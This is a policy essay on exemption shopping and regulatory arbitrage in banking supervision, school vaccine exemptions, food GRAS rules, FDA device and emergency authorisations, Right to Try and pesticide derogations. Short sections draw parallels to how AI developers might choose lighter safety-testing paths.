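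Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to supporting all three claims. The difference in burden is clear because the study compares loans to the same borrower. The added risk is a thinner cushion against losses, though Behn and colleagues did not weigh it against the possible benefits of the reform, such as extra credit from large banks, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks on the standard approach. The evidence on choice is more indirect, because the comparison between loans shows what happened once a bank was using its own models but not why it had adopted them. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

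### Choosing a supervisor

American banks can also choose their supervisor by operating under either a national or a state charter. This is closer to forum shopping than to exemption shopping, but it can affect how strict the rules are in practice, because two examiners can apply the same written rule with very different results.

In 2012, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, 1,333 banks had national charters and a single federal supervisor. About 5,000 had state charters, and state and federal examiners took turns inspecting them every 12 or 18 months. At each inspection, the examiners give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), named after the initials of the six things they assess, including capital and management.

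Weak banks might seek out lenient supervisors, so comparing the average scores of banks under different supervisors would prove little. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) instead used the rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank, since the timetable rather than the bank determined who came next. The main sample covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

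Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. In a 2012 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners. Loans are unlikely to get worse every time a federal examiner arrives, so part of the difference is probably due to how frankly banks reported them.

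States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and in a 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank later. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because the rotation ensures a fair comparison between two examiners of the same bank but not between states. A weak local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks.

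The 2012 version attributed some of the leniency to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator. The 2013 version pointed instead to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. A path can therefore be more lenient than its drafters intended even if nobody involved is dishonest.

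These results describe an older form of the CAMELS ratings. In December 2026, regulators finalised changes intended to link the ratings more closely to a bank's safety, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Comptroller Statement On FFIEC Final Recommendation To Make Changes* (2026).

The rotation study shows that some supervisors impose heavier burdens than others. It doesn't show that banks seek out the lighter ones, because the banks it studied couldn't choose their next supervisor. Evidence of choice has to come from banks that switch charters, and that evidence is mixed. The economist Richard Rosen found that switching often reflects a change in business strategy. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that banks tend to receive better ratings after they switch, which suggests that leniency is part of the reason they do.

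Both explanations may be right. A bank that plans to expand into several states has a good commercial reason to want a national charter, and it may also welcome an examiner who is less worried about its growth. A better rating after a switch might mean only that the bank had fixed its problems beforehand. The most suspicious sequence would be a bad rating, a quick switch, and then a better rating with no change in the bank's loans. Even that wouldn't show that switching added risk unless such banks later failed more often than their new ratings implied. US law now restricts charter conversions by troubled banks, so recent switches may look less suspicious than earlier ones.

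### What carries over to AI developers

The German study has the closest parallel in AI. A developer that tests its own model against a capability threshold is in much the same position as a bank estimating the risk of its own loans, because each designs the measurement and faces a lighter requirement if the result is lower. The developer decides which tasks to set, which tools to give the model and how long to keep trying after the first attempts fail. A team under pressure to release could stop testing while the score is still comfortably below the threshold. As with the loan officer's doubts, no false number would appear, and an outsider who reviewed the test might find nothing wrong.

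Understated risk would be much harder to catch in AI than in banking. Behn and colleagues could compare predictions with outcomes because some borrowers default every year. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks carried out with an AI model's help, so an optimistic test result could go uncontradicted for years.

Another way to check a developer's risk reports is to compare them with its marketing. What a developer tells customers may reveal its real opinion of a model, just as the interest rates banks charged revealed their real opinion of borrowers. Suppose a company advertises a model's expert help with laboratory biology and also reports that the model gives little help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. Both statements can be true, since experts and novices need different kinds of help, but the company should be able to explain the difference.

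A fund that already knows many investors loses almost nothing by not advertising. Similarly, an AI developer that earns most of its revenue from a few large customers would lose little by avoiding a public launch to escape safeguards that apply only to public releases.

The supervisor study is harder to reproduce. California, New York and Illinois have similar AI laws, so several states may eventually judge the same developer's framework. If one state accepted a framework that another questioned, that would be roughly comparable to the change of examiners in the study. But the states don't share a rating scale or take turns judging developers on a fixed schedule.

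The biggest obstacle to applying these finance research methods to AI is the small number of developers. Issuers made more than 34,000 offerings under Regulation D in 2025, but only twelve AI developers have published frameworks, too few for researchers to match one model with hundreds of similar ones.

Developers also find it harder than banks to estimate what each option is worth. A bank can calculate how much capital a lower risk estimate saves, and it repeats the calculation for every loan. A developer has to guess what a month's delay will cost and how regulators will react, often with no earlier case to go by. That should make its choices less precise. But each decision is worth far more than a single loan, so senior executives and lawyers have more reason to examine every option.

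Finally, banks and securities issuers choose among options that others have written. A German bank could use its discretion within Basel II but could not rewrite Basel II to lower its requirements. An AI developer can do something similar by amending its own framework, and the finance evidence does not measure how often companies would lower their own requirements if they could.

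## What happens when exemptions coexist and one is closed: vaccines, food and medical devices

Displacement is easiest to measure when legislators close one exception and leave a similar one open. American states have done this several times with school vaccination. Every state requires children to have certain vaccines before they start school and grants a medical exemption to those for whom a vaccine would be unsafe. Most also exempt children whose parents object on religious grounds, and some accept other personal or philosophical objections.

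A belief exemption resembles self-classification, because parents mostly decide for themselves whether they qualify. A medical exemption is more like a waiver, because it needs a doctor's agreement. Parents are an imperfect stand-in for companies, though. A company that shops for exemptions wants to save time or money, while a parent who objects to vaccines may put up with a lot of inconvenience to avoid them. But a company can pay lawyers to find another exemption.

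### California ends belief exemptions

From the 2016–17 school year, California's SB 277 ended nonmedical (belief-based) vaccine exemptions but kept medical ones. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compared the state with a "synthetic California", a weighted average of other states that matched California's record before the law. Over the next two school years, nonmedical exemptions among children entering kindergarten fell by 2.4 percentage points relative to this comparison, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points, offsetting about a sixth of the fall. The rise was small, but larger than the change in any of the 43 other states the paper tested the same way.

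Their second analysis, which compared counties instead of states, suggests much more displacement. Nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 points and medical exemptions rose by 2.4 points, or 62% of the fall. The two analyses used different data and comparison states, which may explain part of the gap. Medical exemptions rose in every California county. Plumas County had the largest rise, from 1.0% to 10.3% of kindergartners in two years. The county analysis left it out because its population, under 19,000, was too small.

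Both calculations leave out parents who used something other than a medical exemption. *Elimination of Nonmedical Immunization Exemptions in California and School-Entry Vaccine Status* (Delamater, Pingali and colleagues, 2019) counts every route by which a child could start kindergarten without all the required vaccines. One of these is conditional entry, which lets a child start school while catching up on missed doses. The "all other routes" row in the table is the total minus the two named routes, and includes medical exemptions and exemptions for children who are homeschooled or in independent study.

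| Route into kindergarten without all required vaccines | Before SB 277 | First year after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief exemption | 2.37% | 0.56% | −1.81 |
| Conditional entry | 4.43% | 1.91% | −2.52 |
| All other routes | 0.35% | 1.95% | +1.60 |
| Total | 7.15% | 4.42% | −2.73 |

On these figures, other routes replaced at most 88% of the fall in belief exemptions (1.60 out of 1.81 points), since some of those children may have used them for reasons unrelated to the law. Medical exemptions rose by only about half a point over two years, so they can't account for most of the increase in these other routes. Some of the rest may be relabelling, because a homeschooled child whose parents once filed a belief exemption could now fall under the homeschooling exemption without any change in the child's life. That would fit with *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After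 Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions*, which found no associated increase in homeschooling.

The table also raises doubts about how much SB 277 itself increased vaccination. Nyathi and colleagues estimated that coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine rose by 3.3 points, but the net fall in exemptions was only 2.0 points. Stricter conditional entry could explain the difference. California was training school staff at the time on which children qualified for it. In *Vaccination Coverage for Selected Vaccines, Exemption Rates, and Provisional Enrollment*, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attributed the fall in conditional entry to that training. Nyathi and colleagues considered an earlier state initiative on conditional entry and judged it too limited to change their estimate much. In Delamater and colleagues' figures, however, conditional entry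 accounts for nearly all of the first-year improvement.

Displacement may also take time to appear. In the second year, the share of kindergartners without all their vaccines rose by 0.45 percentage points, even though belief exemptions and conditional entry both fell further. More children must have been using the other routes, perhaps because parents and doctors had learned how those routes worked.

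Belief exemptions fell most in the places that had used them most, and vaccination coverage rose most in the counties where it had been low. The number of counties with too little coverage to prevent outbreaks fell from 24 to 12. But Delamater and colleagues compared earlier belief exemptions with the routes still in use and found that the geographic pattern of vaccine refusal persisted after the law. Both findings can be true because a county can improve a great deal and still be well behind its neighbours.

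### Tightening the path that stayed open

In 2019, California passed SB 276, which put medical exemptions under state review. By then almost all of the state's remaining exemptions were medical, so its overall exemption rate approximates the medical exemption rate. The CDC's annual *Vaccination Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption Rates Among Children in Kindergarten* reports an overall rate of 0.6% for 2018–19. The 2020–21 edition lists about 0.8% for 2019–20 and 0.5% for 2020–21. The temporary rise could reflect parents hurrying to get an exemption before the review began, but a change of 0.2 points could easily have other causes.

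A fall of more than a third in one year is consistent with an effective review. But that was also the first full school year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the national exemption rate also fell by 0.3 points, although from a much higher starting point of 2.5%.

As exemptions fell in California, MMR coverage also fell, from 96.5% in 2018–19 to 95.1% in 2020–21. The share of kindergartners who lacked the full MMR course and had neither an exemption nor conditional entry was at least 1.2% in 2018–19 and at least 3.7% in 2020–21. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, since it closed clinics and moved lessons online. Still, someone who looked only at the exemption rate would have concluded that compliance was improving.

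New York repealed its nonmedical exemption in 2019, and *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* followed schools outside New York City until 2021–22. Coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points in nonpublic schools and 0.9 points in public ones, while medical exemptions fell by 0.1 points. Parents therefore didn't switch to medical exemptions, although many in California had. The cost formula would predict this if medical exemptions were harder to get in New York, but the states also differ in other ways.

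### Vermont keeps its religious exemption

Vermont repealed its philosophical exemption in 2016 but kept its religious one. The two are close substitutes, because neither requires a doctor and officials can't easily test whether a parent's religious objection is sincere. *Religious Vaccine Exemptions in Kindergartners* (Williams, Rice and colleagues, 2019) found that religious exemptions rose from an average of 0.5% of kindergartners in the five years before the repeal to 3.7% in the two years after it. Growing religious belief is an unlikely explanation, since Vermont ranked 48th of the 50 states for religiosity the year before the repeal.

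Religious and philosophical exemptions together fell from 5.7% to 3.7%. Philosophical exemptions must therefore have averaged 5.2% before the repeal, and the 3.2-point rise in religious exemptions replaced 62% of them. In a year group of about 6,500 children, that means roughly 340 fewer philosophical exemptions and 210 more religious ones.

Religious exemptions also rose elsewhere, by about half a point on average across the states that Williams and colleagues studied. Even if Vermont would have had the same rise without the repeal, the displaced share would still be about half. A more serious limitation is that each year's kindergartners are different children, so the figures show that the new parents used the religious exemption far more than the previous group, but not that any particular parent switched. Williams and colleagues cite two small studies of individual parents, which suggest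 that some do claim a religious exemption when they have no other.

Some of Vermont's increase in vaccination came before the repeal took full effect. Coverage rose 2 points to 89.7% in 2015–16, according to Vermont Public's *Vermont's Vaccination Rates and Religious Exemptions Up Slightly* (2016), and a state official attributed the rise to several factors, starting with greater awareness among parents.

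Differences between states follow the same pattern. In states where parents could choose between a religious and a personal belief exemption, an average of 0.41% of kindergartners had a religious one, compared with 1.63% in states where the religious exemption was the only nonmedical option. Differences in religious belief could account for some of this gap, because Williams and colleagues lacked the yearly data to adjust for them. But the Vermont result makes it likely that many parents claim whichever nonmedical exemption the law offers.

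### Whether harder procedures reduce exemptions

Legislators can also leave an exemption open but make it harder to obtain. Some states have accepted a signature on a form, while others have required a notary, a letter or a visit to a health professional. Saad Omer and colleagues published an influential comparison of state rules in 2006, and later researchers have used similar scales of difficulty. *Parental attitudes and perceptions associated with childhood vaccine exemptions in high-exemption schools* summarises this research as showing that states with more demanding procedures have fewer exemptions, and that states with easy procedures have lower vaccination coverage and more whooping cough and measles.

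The cost formula predicts this for people who don't feel strongly about vaccines. A busy parent whose child has missed one dose may find it easier to sign a form than to book an appointment. If the form needs a notary, the appointment becomes easier, though a parent who firmly opposes vaccines will still visit the notary.

The studies compare whole states, however, and states don't choose their procedures at random. Legislators may find it easier to pass strict rules where most voters already favour vaccination and exemption rates would be low anyway. One study, by Williams and colleagues, found no clear difference in religious exemptions between states with easy, medium and difficult procedures, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a reduction of almost half.

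Changes within a single state are somewhat more convincing. Nyathi and colleagues note that California's nonmedical exemptions fell slightly in 2014, after the state began requiring a document signed by a health professional.

In the 2023–24 school year, the share of kindergartners with a vaccine exemption ranged from less than 0.1% in West Virginia to 14.3% in Idaho, according to the CDC's *Coverage with Selected Vaccines and Exemption Rates Among Children in Kindergarten*. West Virginia allowed no nonmedical exemptions and reviewed medical ones centrally, so parents there had no other exemption that was easy to get.

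### Three routes for a new food ingredient

The US government has left the least demanding route open for food ingredients for decades. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) describes companies putting new ingredients on the market this way for nearly 70 years.

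| Route | Who decides | What the company does | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive petition | The FDA, before the ingredient goes on sale | Submits its safety evidence and waits for approval | The FDA's decision |
| Voluntary GRAS notice | The company, though the FDA may disagree | Sends the FDA its evidence and reasoning | The notice and the FDA's response |
| Unpublished GRAS determination | The company | Reaches its own conclusion from evidence that should already be public | Usually nothing |

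On paper, all three routes have the same safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and are supposed to differ only in who checks that it is met.

*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, gives the FDA's best estimates of their use. Companies filed 1,309 voluntary notices between 1998 and March 2025. Nobody knows how many unpublished determinations they made. A 2011 study based partly on interviews with the food industry estimated 1,000, and the FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000. If the number is 2,000, the midpoint, companies told the FDA about roughly 40% of these substances. The estimate excludes 1,740 flavourings that a flavour industry panel has judged to be GRAS and that FDA regulations don't separately authorise. Counting these as decisions made without the FDA lowers the notified share to about a quarter.

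The paperwork for a notice seems too cheap to explain why so many companies skip it. The FDA estimates that it takes about 180 hours of staff time, or around $12,000 at the wage rate in its analysis. This excludes any new safety studies, but a company that is sure its ingredient is safe should already have the evidence. Companies may be more concerned that the FDA will give an unwelcome answer, especially as that answer would be public.

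Past notices suggest how companies deal with that possibility. Of the 1,215 notices the FDA had finished with, it rejected only 23 for lacking a sufficient basis and stopped evaluating another 231 at the company's request. Some of those companies may have wanted to gather more data and try again. But notices are voluntary, so a company that withdrew one and still believed its ingredient was GRAS could still sell it, relying on its own determination. The FDA's totals don't show how many did.

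They also do not show that the unnotified ingredients are more dangerous. The FDA says it is uncertain whether companies that made their own determinations are more or less likely to need additional data. It does report that some ingredients sold as GRAS were linked to adverse events, and it later concluded that they did not qualify.

Companies sometimes choose more contact with the regulator when it benefits them. They rarely file GRAS notices for substances that touch food, such as packaging materials. According to the FDA, they generally prefer a separate notification programme because it gives them market exclusivity.

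### The proposal to end unpublished determinations

On August 11, 2026, the FDA published a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), that would make the notices mandatory. The public can comment until December 9, so as of early December the rule is still a proposal and unpublished determinations remain lawful.

The proposal would end the secrecy but leave the decision with the company. A company could still sell an ingredient without waiting for the FDA's answer, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. In *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026), Brian Ronholm and Michael Hansen of the advocacy group Consumer Reports object that the proposal would change less than it appears to. They also cite media reports in which FDA staff warned that the agency lacks the resources to carry it out.

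If the rule takes effect, displacement could show up in two places. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* lists seven exceptions to the new requirement, and a sudden rise in ingredients that fit one of them would be suspicious. The other place is a temporary, simpler submission for ingredients already on sale when the rule takes effect. The FDA expects this submission to take about 32 hours of work instead of 180, and companies would not have to include their safety data at first. A company with an ingredient almost ready would have a reason to launch it before then.

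Companies should have plenty of time to plan. The rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA publishes a final version, and the duty to notify would apply 18 months after that, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. Opponents may also argue that the FDA has no legal power to require notices. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* called legal challenges "virtually certain" and a final rule unlikely before late 2028. That estimate dates from when the FDA still planned to publish the proposal in December 2026, so the rule could come somewhat sooner. A Senate bill, S. 3122, would settle the question of authority by writing mandatory notices into law.

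### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA also decides which AI products can be sold as medical devices in the United States, using three main routes. The 510(k) route is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called its predicate. The company has to show this equivalence, which usually takes much less evidence than proving from scratch that a device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but carry low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices, for which the FDA's general rules and special controls aren't enough to assure safety and effectiveness.

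Almost every AI device takes the first route, 510(k). A study of the FDA's public list, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 had gone through it. *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, gives the same share from a larger tally.

| Route | AI devices on the FDA's list | Share |
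|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

A device company often has only one suitable route, whereas Vermont's parents could choose between two exemptions. So the fact that 96% of the devices on the list took the lightest route doesn't by itself show exemption shopping on a huge scale. Suppose a company develops software that flags possible tumours on lung scans, and a dozen similar products are already on sale. The 510(k) route exists for products like this, and the company couldn't use De Novo because its software has a predicate.

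The 510(k) share also tends to sustain itself, because a new kind of device that the FDA authorises through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones. The first company to market a new type of software therefore does the harder work, and its competitors can use 510(k). A high share is expected where many companies sell similar products, and radiology dominates the list.

Companies still have some choice, mainly in how they describe a product and which predicate they compare it with. The developer of the lung software could say that it diagnoses cancer, or only that it moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The second claim may be easier to match to an existing device, even if hospitals use the software in much the same way. Narrowing the claim for that reason would be regulatory arbitrage.

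The overall share doesn't show how often companies stretch a comparison to qualify for 510(k). If they had done so for a tenth of the 510(k) devices, that would be about 155 devices, nearly four times as many as have ever gone through De Novo, and the table would look the same. To find these devices, researchers would have to compare each device with its claimed predicate and check how doctors use it. If the FDA stopped accepting a popular predicate, researchers could also see whether the companies that had relied on it moved to De Novo or found another predicate.

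Some companies may avoid all three routes. The FDA regulates only some AI health care applications as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and hospitals also use AI for administrative and financial work. A company that can present its product as an administrative tool may not need the FDA's permission. Companies that use this scope exclusion, the lightest path, don't appear on the FDA's list, which contains only authorised devices.

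## Emergency and temporary authorisations

The FDA's ordinary routes to market give a company permanent permission to sell. Emergency permissions, such as the urgent-use derogation in the EU's AI Act, are granted on weaker evidence and depend on a later event, such as an expiry date or a full review, to make up for it. A company can therefore shop between routes by entering through the emergency one when an ordinary one was open, or by staying on it after the emergency has passed.

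### How the FDA authorises a product in an emergency

In the United States, the main emergency route for medical products is the emergency use authorisation (EUA), which allows the FDA to permit an unapproved drug, vaccine, test or device, or a new use of an approved one. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The declaration can be based on an actual or potential domestic, military or public health emergency, or on a material threat to national security or public health. The danger must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, a category that includes new infectious diseases.

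Unlike self-classification, this path requires an emergency declaration, which a manufacturer can't make itself. But one declaration can support many authorisations, and once it is in force, each product needs only the FDA's agreement.

The FDA can authorise a product if it concludes that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" against that disease, that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no approved alternative is both adequate and available. The last condition can be met even when an approved drug exists, if supplies are too small or some patients can't take it.

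| | Emergency use authorisation | Ordinary approval of a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A government declaration | None |
| Evidence that it works | A reasonable belief that it "may be effective", based on all the evidence so far | Substantial evidence, normally from well-controlled clinical trials |
| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available one | Approved rivals don't block approval |
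| Review time | Hours or days in urgent cases, if the FDA has already seen the data | Usually months |
| How it ends | With the declaration, or earlier if the FDA revokes it | No fixed end |

The evidence for an EUA can include foreign trials, animal studies and laboratory work. Accepting weaker evidence makes sense when patients will die waiting for better evidence. Suppose a disease kills 200 of every 1,000 patients, and a drug has an even chance of saving 50 of them but will certainly kill 5 through side effects. On average it would save 25 patients and kill 5, so it is worth using before anyone knows whether it works. Against a disease that kills 2 in 1,000, the same drug could save at most 2 patients and would still kill 5. The FDA doesn't apply a formula like this, but it expects more evidence when an emergency is only a possibility and, except in the most catastrophic scenarios, expects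 to authorise only fairly mature products in advance.

An authorisation comes with conditions that add to the burden of this path. As far as the emergency allows, the maker of an unapproved product must keep records, and the FDA must arrange monitoring of adverse events. Doctors and patients must be told about the risks and the alternatives. Patients must also be told that they can refuse the product, although the usual informed consent rules don't apply. The FDA can restrict who distributes the product and how the company advertises it, and it publishes every authorisation with its reasons.

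An EUA normally lasts as long as the declaration behind it. The FDA can revoke it sooner, for example if new data show that the product doesn't work or inspectors find serious problems at the factory. Patients who have already started treatment can continue if their doctor considers it necessary. After a year, the FDA has to tell the company in writing what is preventing full approval and what each of them must do to resolve it.

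None of this sets a final date. In March 2023, according to an FDA presentation, the health department widened the basis for its Covid-19 authorisations to include the "significant potential" for a public health emergency, and the authorisations stayed in force. Hospitals and laboratories still relied on those products, so ending the authorisations suddenly could have done harm. But a manufacturer that expects an extension has less reason to seek full approval quickly.

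### Antibody tests in 2020

In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests, which look in the blood for signs of a past infection, without even an emergency use authorisation (EUA). Under a policy dated March 16, a commercial manufacturer had to check that its test worked, notify the FDA and put certain information on the label. According to National Law Review's *FDA Updates Policy to Curb Unreliable COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, the agency reasoned that the tests weren't meant to diagnose people who were currently ill, and that having them early could help to show how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies gave immunity.

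Thirty-seven manufacturers had notified the FDA by the end of March. By the end of April the number had risen to 164, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. Two senior FDA officials later admitted in a commentary that many of the tests did not work well, according to CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021).

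A small error rate matters a great deal when few people have had the virus. If 5% of a town has had it, a test that catches every past infection but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will produce about 50 correct positives and 48 false ones for every 1,000 people. Nearly half of those who think they may be immune will never have had the virus.

The two officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, concluded that they should not have let these tests onto the market without review. MD+DI, a trade publication, quotes their admission that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen", although they thought other factors may have driven the surge in tests. MedTech Dive reports that these factors included government officials promoting antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy. Demand therefore rose just as the policy removed the review requirement, and the two effects can't be separated using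 the number of manufacturers.

Tests for current infection offer a rough comparison with antibody tests. Demand for them was also very strong, but according to a letter from the FDA (2020), the agency had deliberately given their makers less flexibility. Very few of these tests reached the market by notification, and their makers generally sold their own products. Sellers of antibody tests also offered products made by other companies, typically outside the United States.

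This suggests the lenient policy attracted a different kind of seller. A company that develops its own test has a laboratory and a reputation to protect, while an importer can enter with a supplier's data and leave when sales fall. The comparison is imperfect because a simple antibody test is also easier to make and import.

The FDA had authorised several antibody tests before it changed the policy, so some manufacturers had applied for an EUA even though they didn't need one. They may have wanted the authorisation to show to hospitals, which had no other easy way to tell a good test from a bad one.

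In May, the FDA began requiring manufacturers to submit an EUA request, with supporting data, within 10 business days of notifying the agency, according to Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020). The National Cancer Institute also started testing the manufacturers' claims independently. Shuren and Stenzel, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform the FDA's authorisations.

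A company could still start selling a test immediately, before anyone had reviewed its data. But the change made the FDA more likely to reject the test soon afterwards, so importing a test without checking it first became riskier. Shuren and Stenzel came to favour a stricter system, in which the FDA authorises every test before it is sold and has a faster way to evaluate tests in an emergency.

### Why few people use the Right to Try Act

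An exception that requires little review does not always attract many companies. Many companies sold antibody tests under an exception that required almost no review, but hardly anyone used the Right to Try Act of 2018, which involved the FDA even less.

Before the Right to Try Act, seriously ill Americans could already get unapproved drugs outside a clinical trial through the FDA's expanded access programme. Under that programme, the manufacturer has to agree to supply the drug, the FDA has to permit its use, and an ethics board oversees the treatment. The Act still requires the manufacturer's consent but removes the FDA permission and the ethics board oversight, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains. To qualify under the Act, a patient needs a life-threatening illness, no remaining approved treatment and no way to join a trial of the drug. The Act also shields manufacturers from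 most lawsuits over the drugs they supply and limits the FDA's use of a patient's bad outcome when the agency later reviews the drug for approval.

The table combines figures from the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* and *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. The expanded access figures cover requests to use a drug or biological product in a single patient and are for fiscal years, which end in September.

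| Year | Expanded access requests | Requests the FDA allowed | Drugs supplied under Right to Try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 12 in all from May 2018 to December 2022 |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | Included above |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | Included above |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | Included above |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 4 |

Companies reported another five drugs under Right to Try in 2024. The 2020 surge in expanded access came mostly from emergency requests for biological products, probably Covid-19 treatments such as blood plasma from recovered patients.

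The columns count different things. One drug under Right to Try could have reached many patients, and the FDA doesn't publish how many. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports a fairer comparison from a survey of 238 community oncologists, in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

Part of the explanation is that the Act had very little burden to remove. Over the five years in the table, the FDA allowed all but 158 of 17,964 requests, a refusal rate below 1%. It had also allowed more than 99% of requests between 2010 and 2015, before the Act. In those years it usually decided emergency requests immediately by phone and took a median of four days to decide the others. The application form now takes about 45 minutes to complete.

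The FDA had reasons for its few refusals. According to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive*, the agency received many requests for a single biological product in fiscal 2018 and concluded that the risks were unreasonable or that it had too little information to judge. Patients who wanted that product had the most to gain from a route that bypassed the FDA, but the agency's review was also most likely to protect them.

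In *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, the former FDA official Peter Lurie describes companies as far more likely than the FDA to refuse requests for unapproved drugs. The Right to Try law still lets companies refuse these requests.

Companies that do agree often prefer to have the FDA involved. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University working group on access to unapproved drugs, points out that a company has little incentive to avoid the agency whose approval it is seeking. The FDA can also use confidential data from other patients and trials, and may change a treatment plan because of a danger the patient's doctor couldn't have known about. Johnson & Johnson's policy calls for FDA oversight for this reason. Protection from lawsuits doesn't prevent a patient's death from damaging a drug's reputation. Many doctors are wary too, and the American Society of Clinical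 Oncology opposes the Act for ignoring patient protections without improving access.

Right to Try therefore has fewer formal requirements, but it is probably not less burdensome overall for a large drug company. The cost formula can account for this if it includes the company's future dealings with its regulator. But this fix is risky, because any surprising choice can be explained afterwards by adding a hidden cost. The explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted something new, for instance that companies with no plans to seek FDA approval use Right to Try more than large drug makers do. The FDA's annual counts can't confirm this, because they don't name the companies.

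The Act may have helped some patients indirectly. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported it and now thinks it has failed, argues that the publicity taught people about expanded access and forced the FDA to simplify the application. If he is right, the Act made the stricter route easier to use, even though few people used the exception it created. Expanded access requests grew between 2019 and 2023, but not much at first. RAPS counted 1,757 requests of all kinds in fiscal 2016, two years before the Act.

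An AI developer might likewise volunteer for outside review that is quick and rarely ends in refusal, especially if the reviewer controls something the developer will need later, such as a government contract. The developer would have much less reason to volunteer if it expected the review to take months or thought its model might fail.

### Pesticide emergencies that return every year

Farmers face many of the same pests every spring, so an emergency exemption for a pesticide can become routine.

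In the United States, section 18 of the federal pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit an unregistered use in an emergency, at the request of a state or federal agency. Most of these exemptions last no more than a year. A state can apply again, but the EPA then considers what progress has been made towards registering the use. In the EU, Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days when no other reasonable means would contain a danger to crops. The state can issue a similar authorisation the following year.

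The main legal dispute has been about neonicotinoids, insecticides that are dangerous to bees. In 2018, the EU banned the outdoor use of seeds treated with several of them. France then allowed them on sugar beet under emergency derogations in 2021 and 2022. Belgium allowed two of the banned substances on sugar beet and other crops. Two campaign groups challenged six of the Belgian authorisations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*.

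The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-162/21, ruled against Belgium, holding that member states can't use Article 53 to allow treated seeds that EU law expressly prohibits. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d’État, then revoked both French derogations, as its *Neonicotinoids* explains. Agence Europe's *Neonicotinoids, Belgian Council of State annuls Belgium’s abusive derogations* reports that the Belgian court annulled Belgium's derogations in October 2023. The rulings came after the 2021 and 2022 growing seasons, so French growers who had used the treated seeds had already benefited.

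The judgment rested on the express ban, not on how often a country had granted the same exemption, so it didn't settle whether a pest that appears every year can be an emergency. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, thought derogations should be only for exceptional circumstances. The campaign group PAN Europe (2023) wants the European Commission to put that view into its guidance, and wants the ruling to cover pesticides that the EU refused to approve on health or environmental grounds as well as those it has expressly banned. Member states were unsure of the ruling's scope, and the European Commission (2023) met them in February to discuss it.

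AgroPages, a trade publication, reported that the ruling would end half of all emergency derogations. Growers who lost their treated seeds could still request a derogation for a different pesticide. A rise in those requests after January 2023 would be evidence that growers were switching from one derogation to another, although a bad year for pests could also cause a rise.

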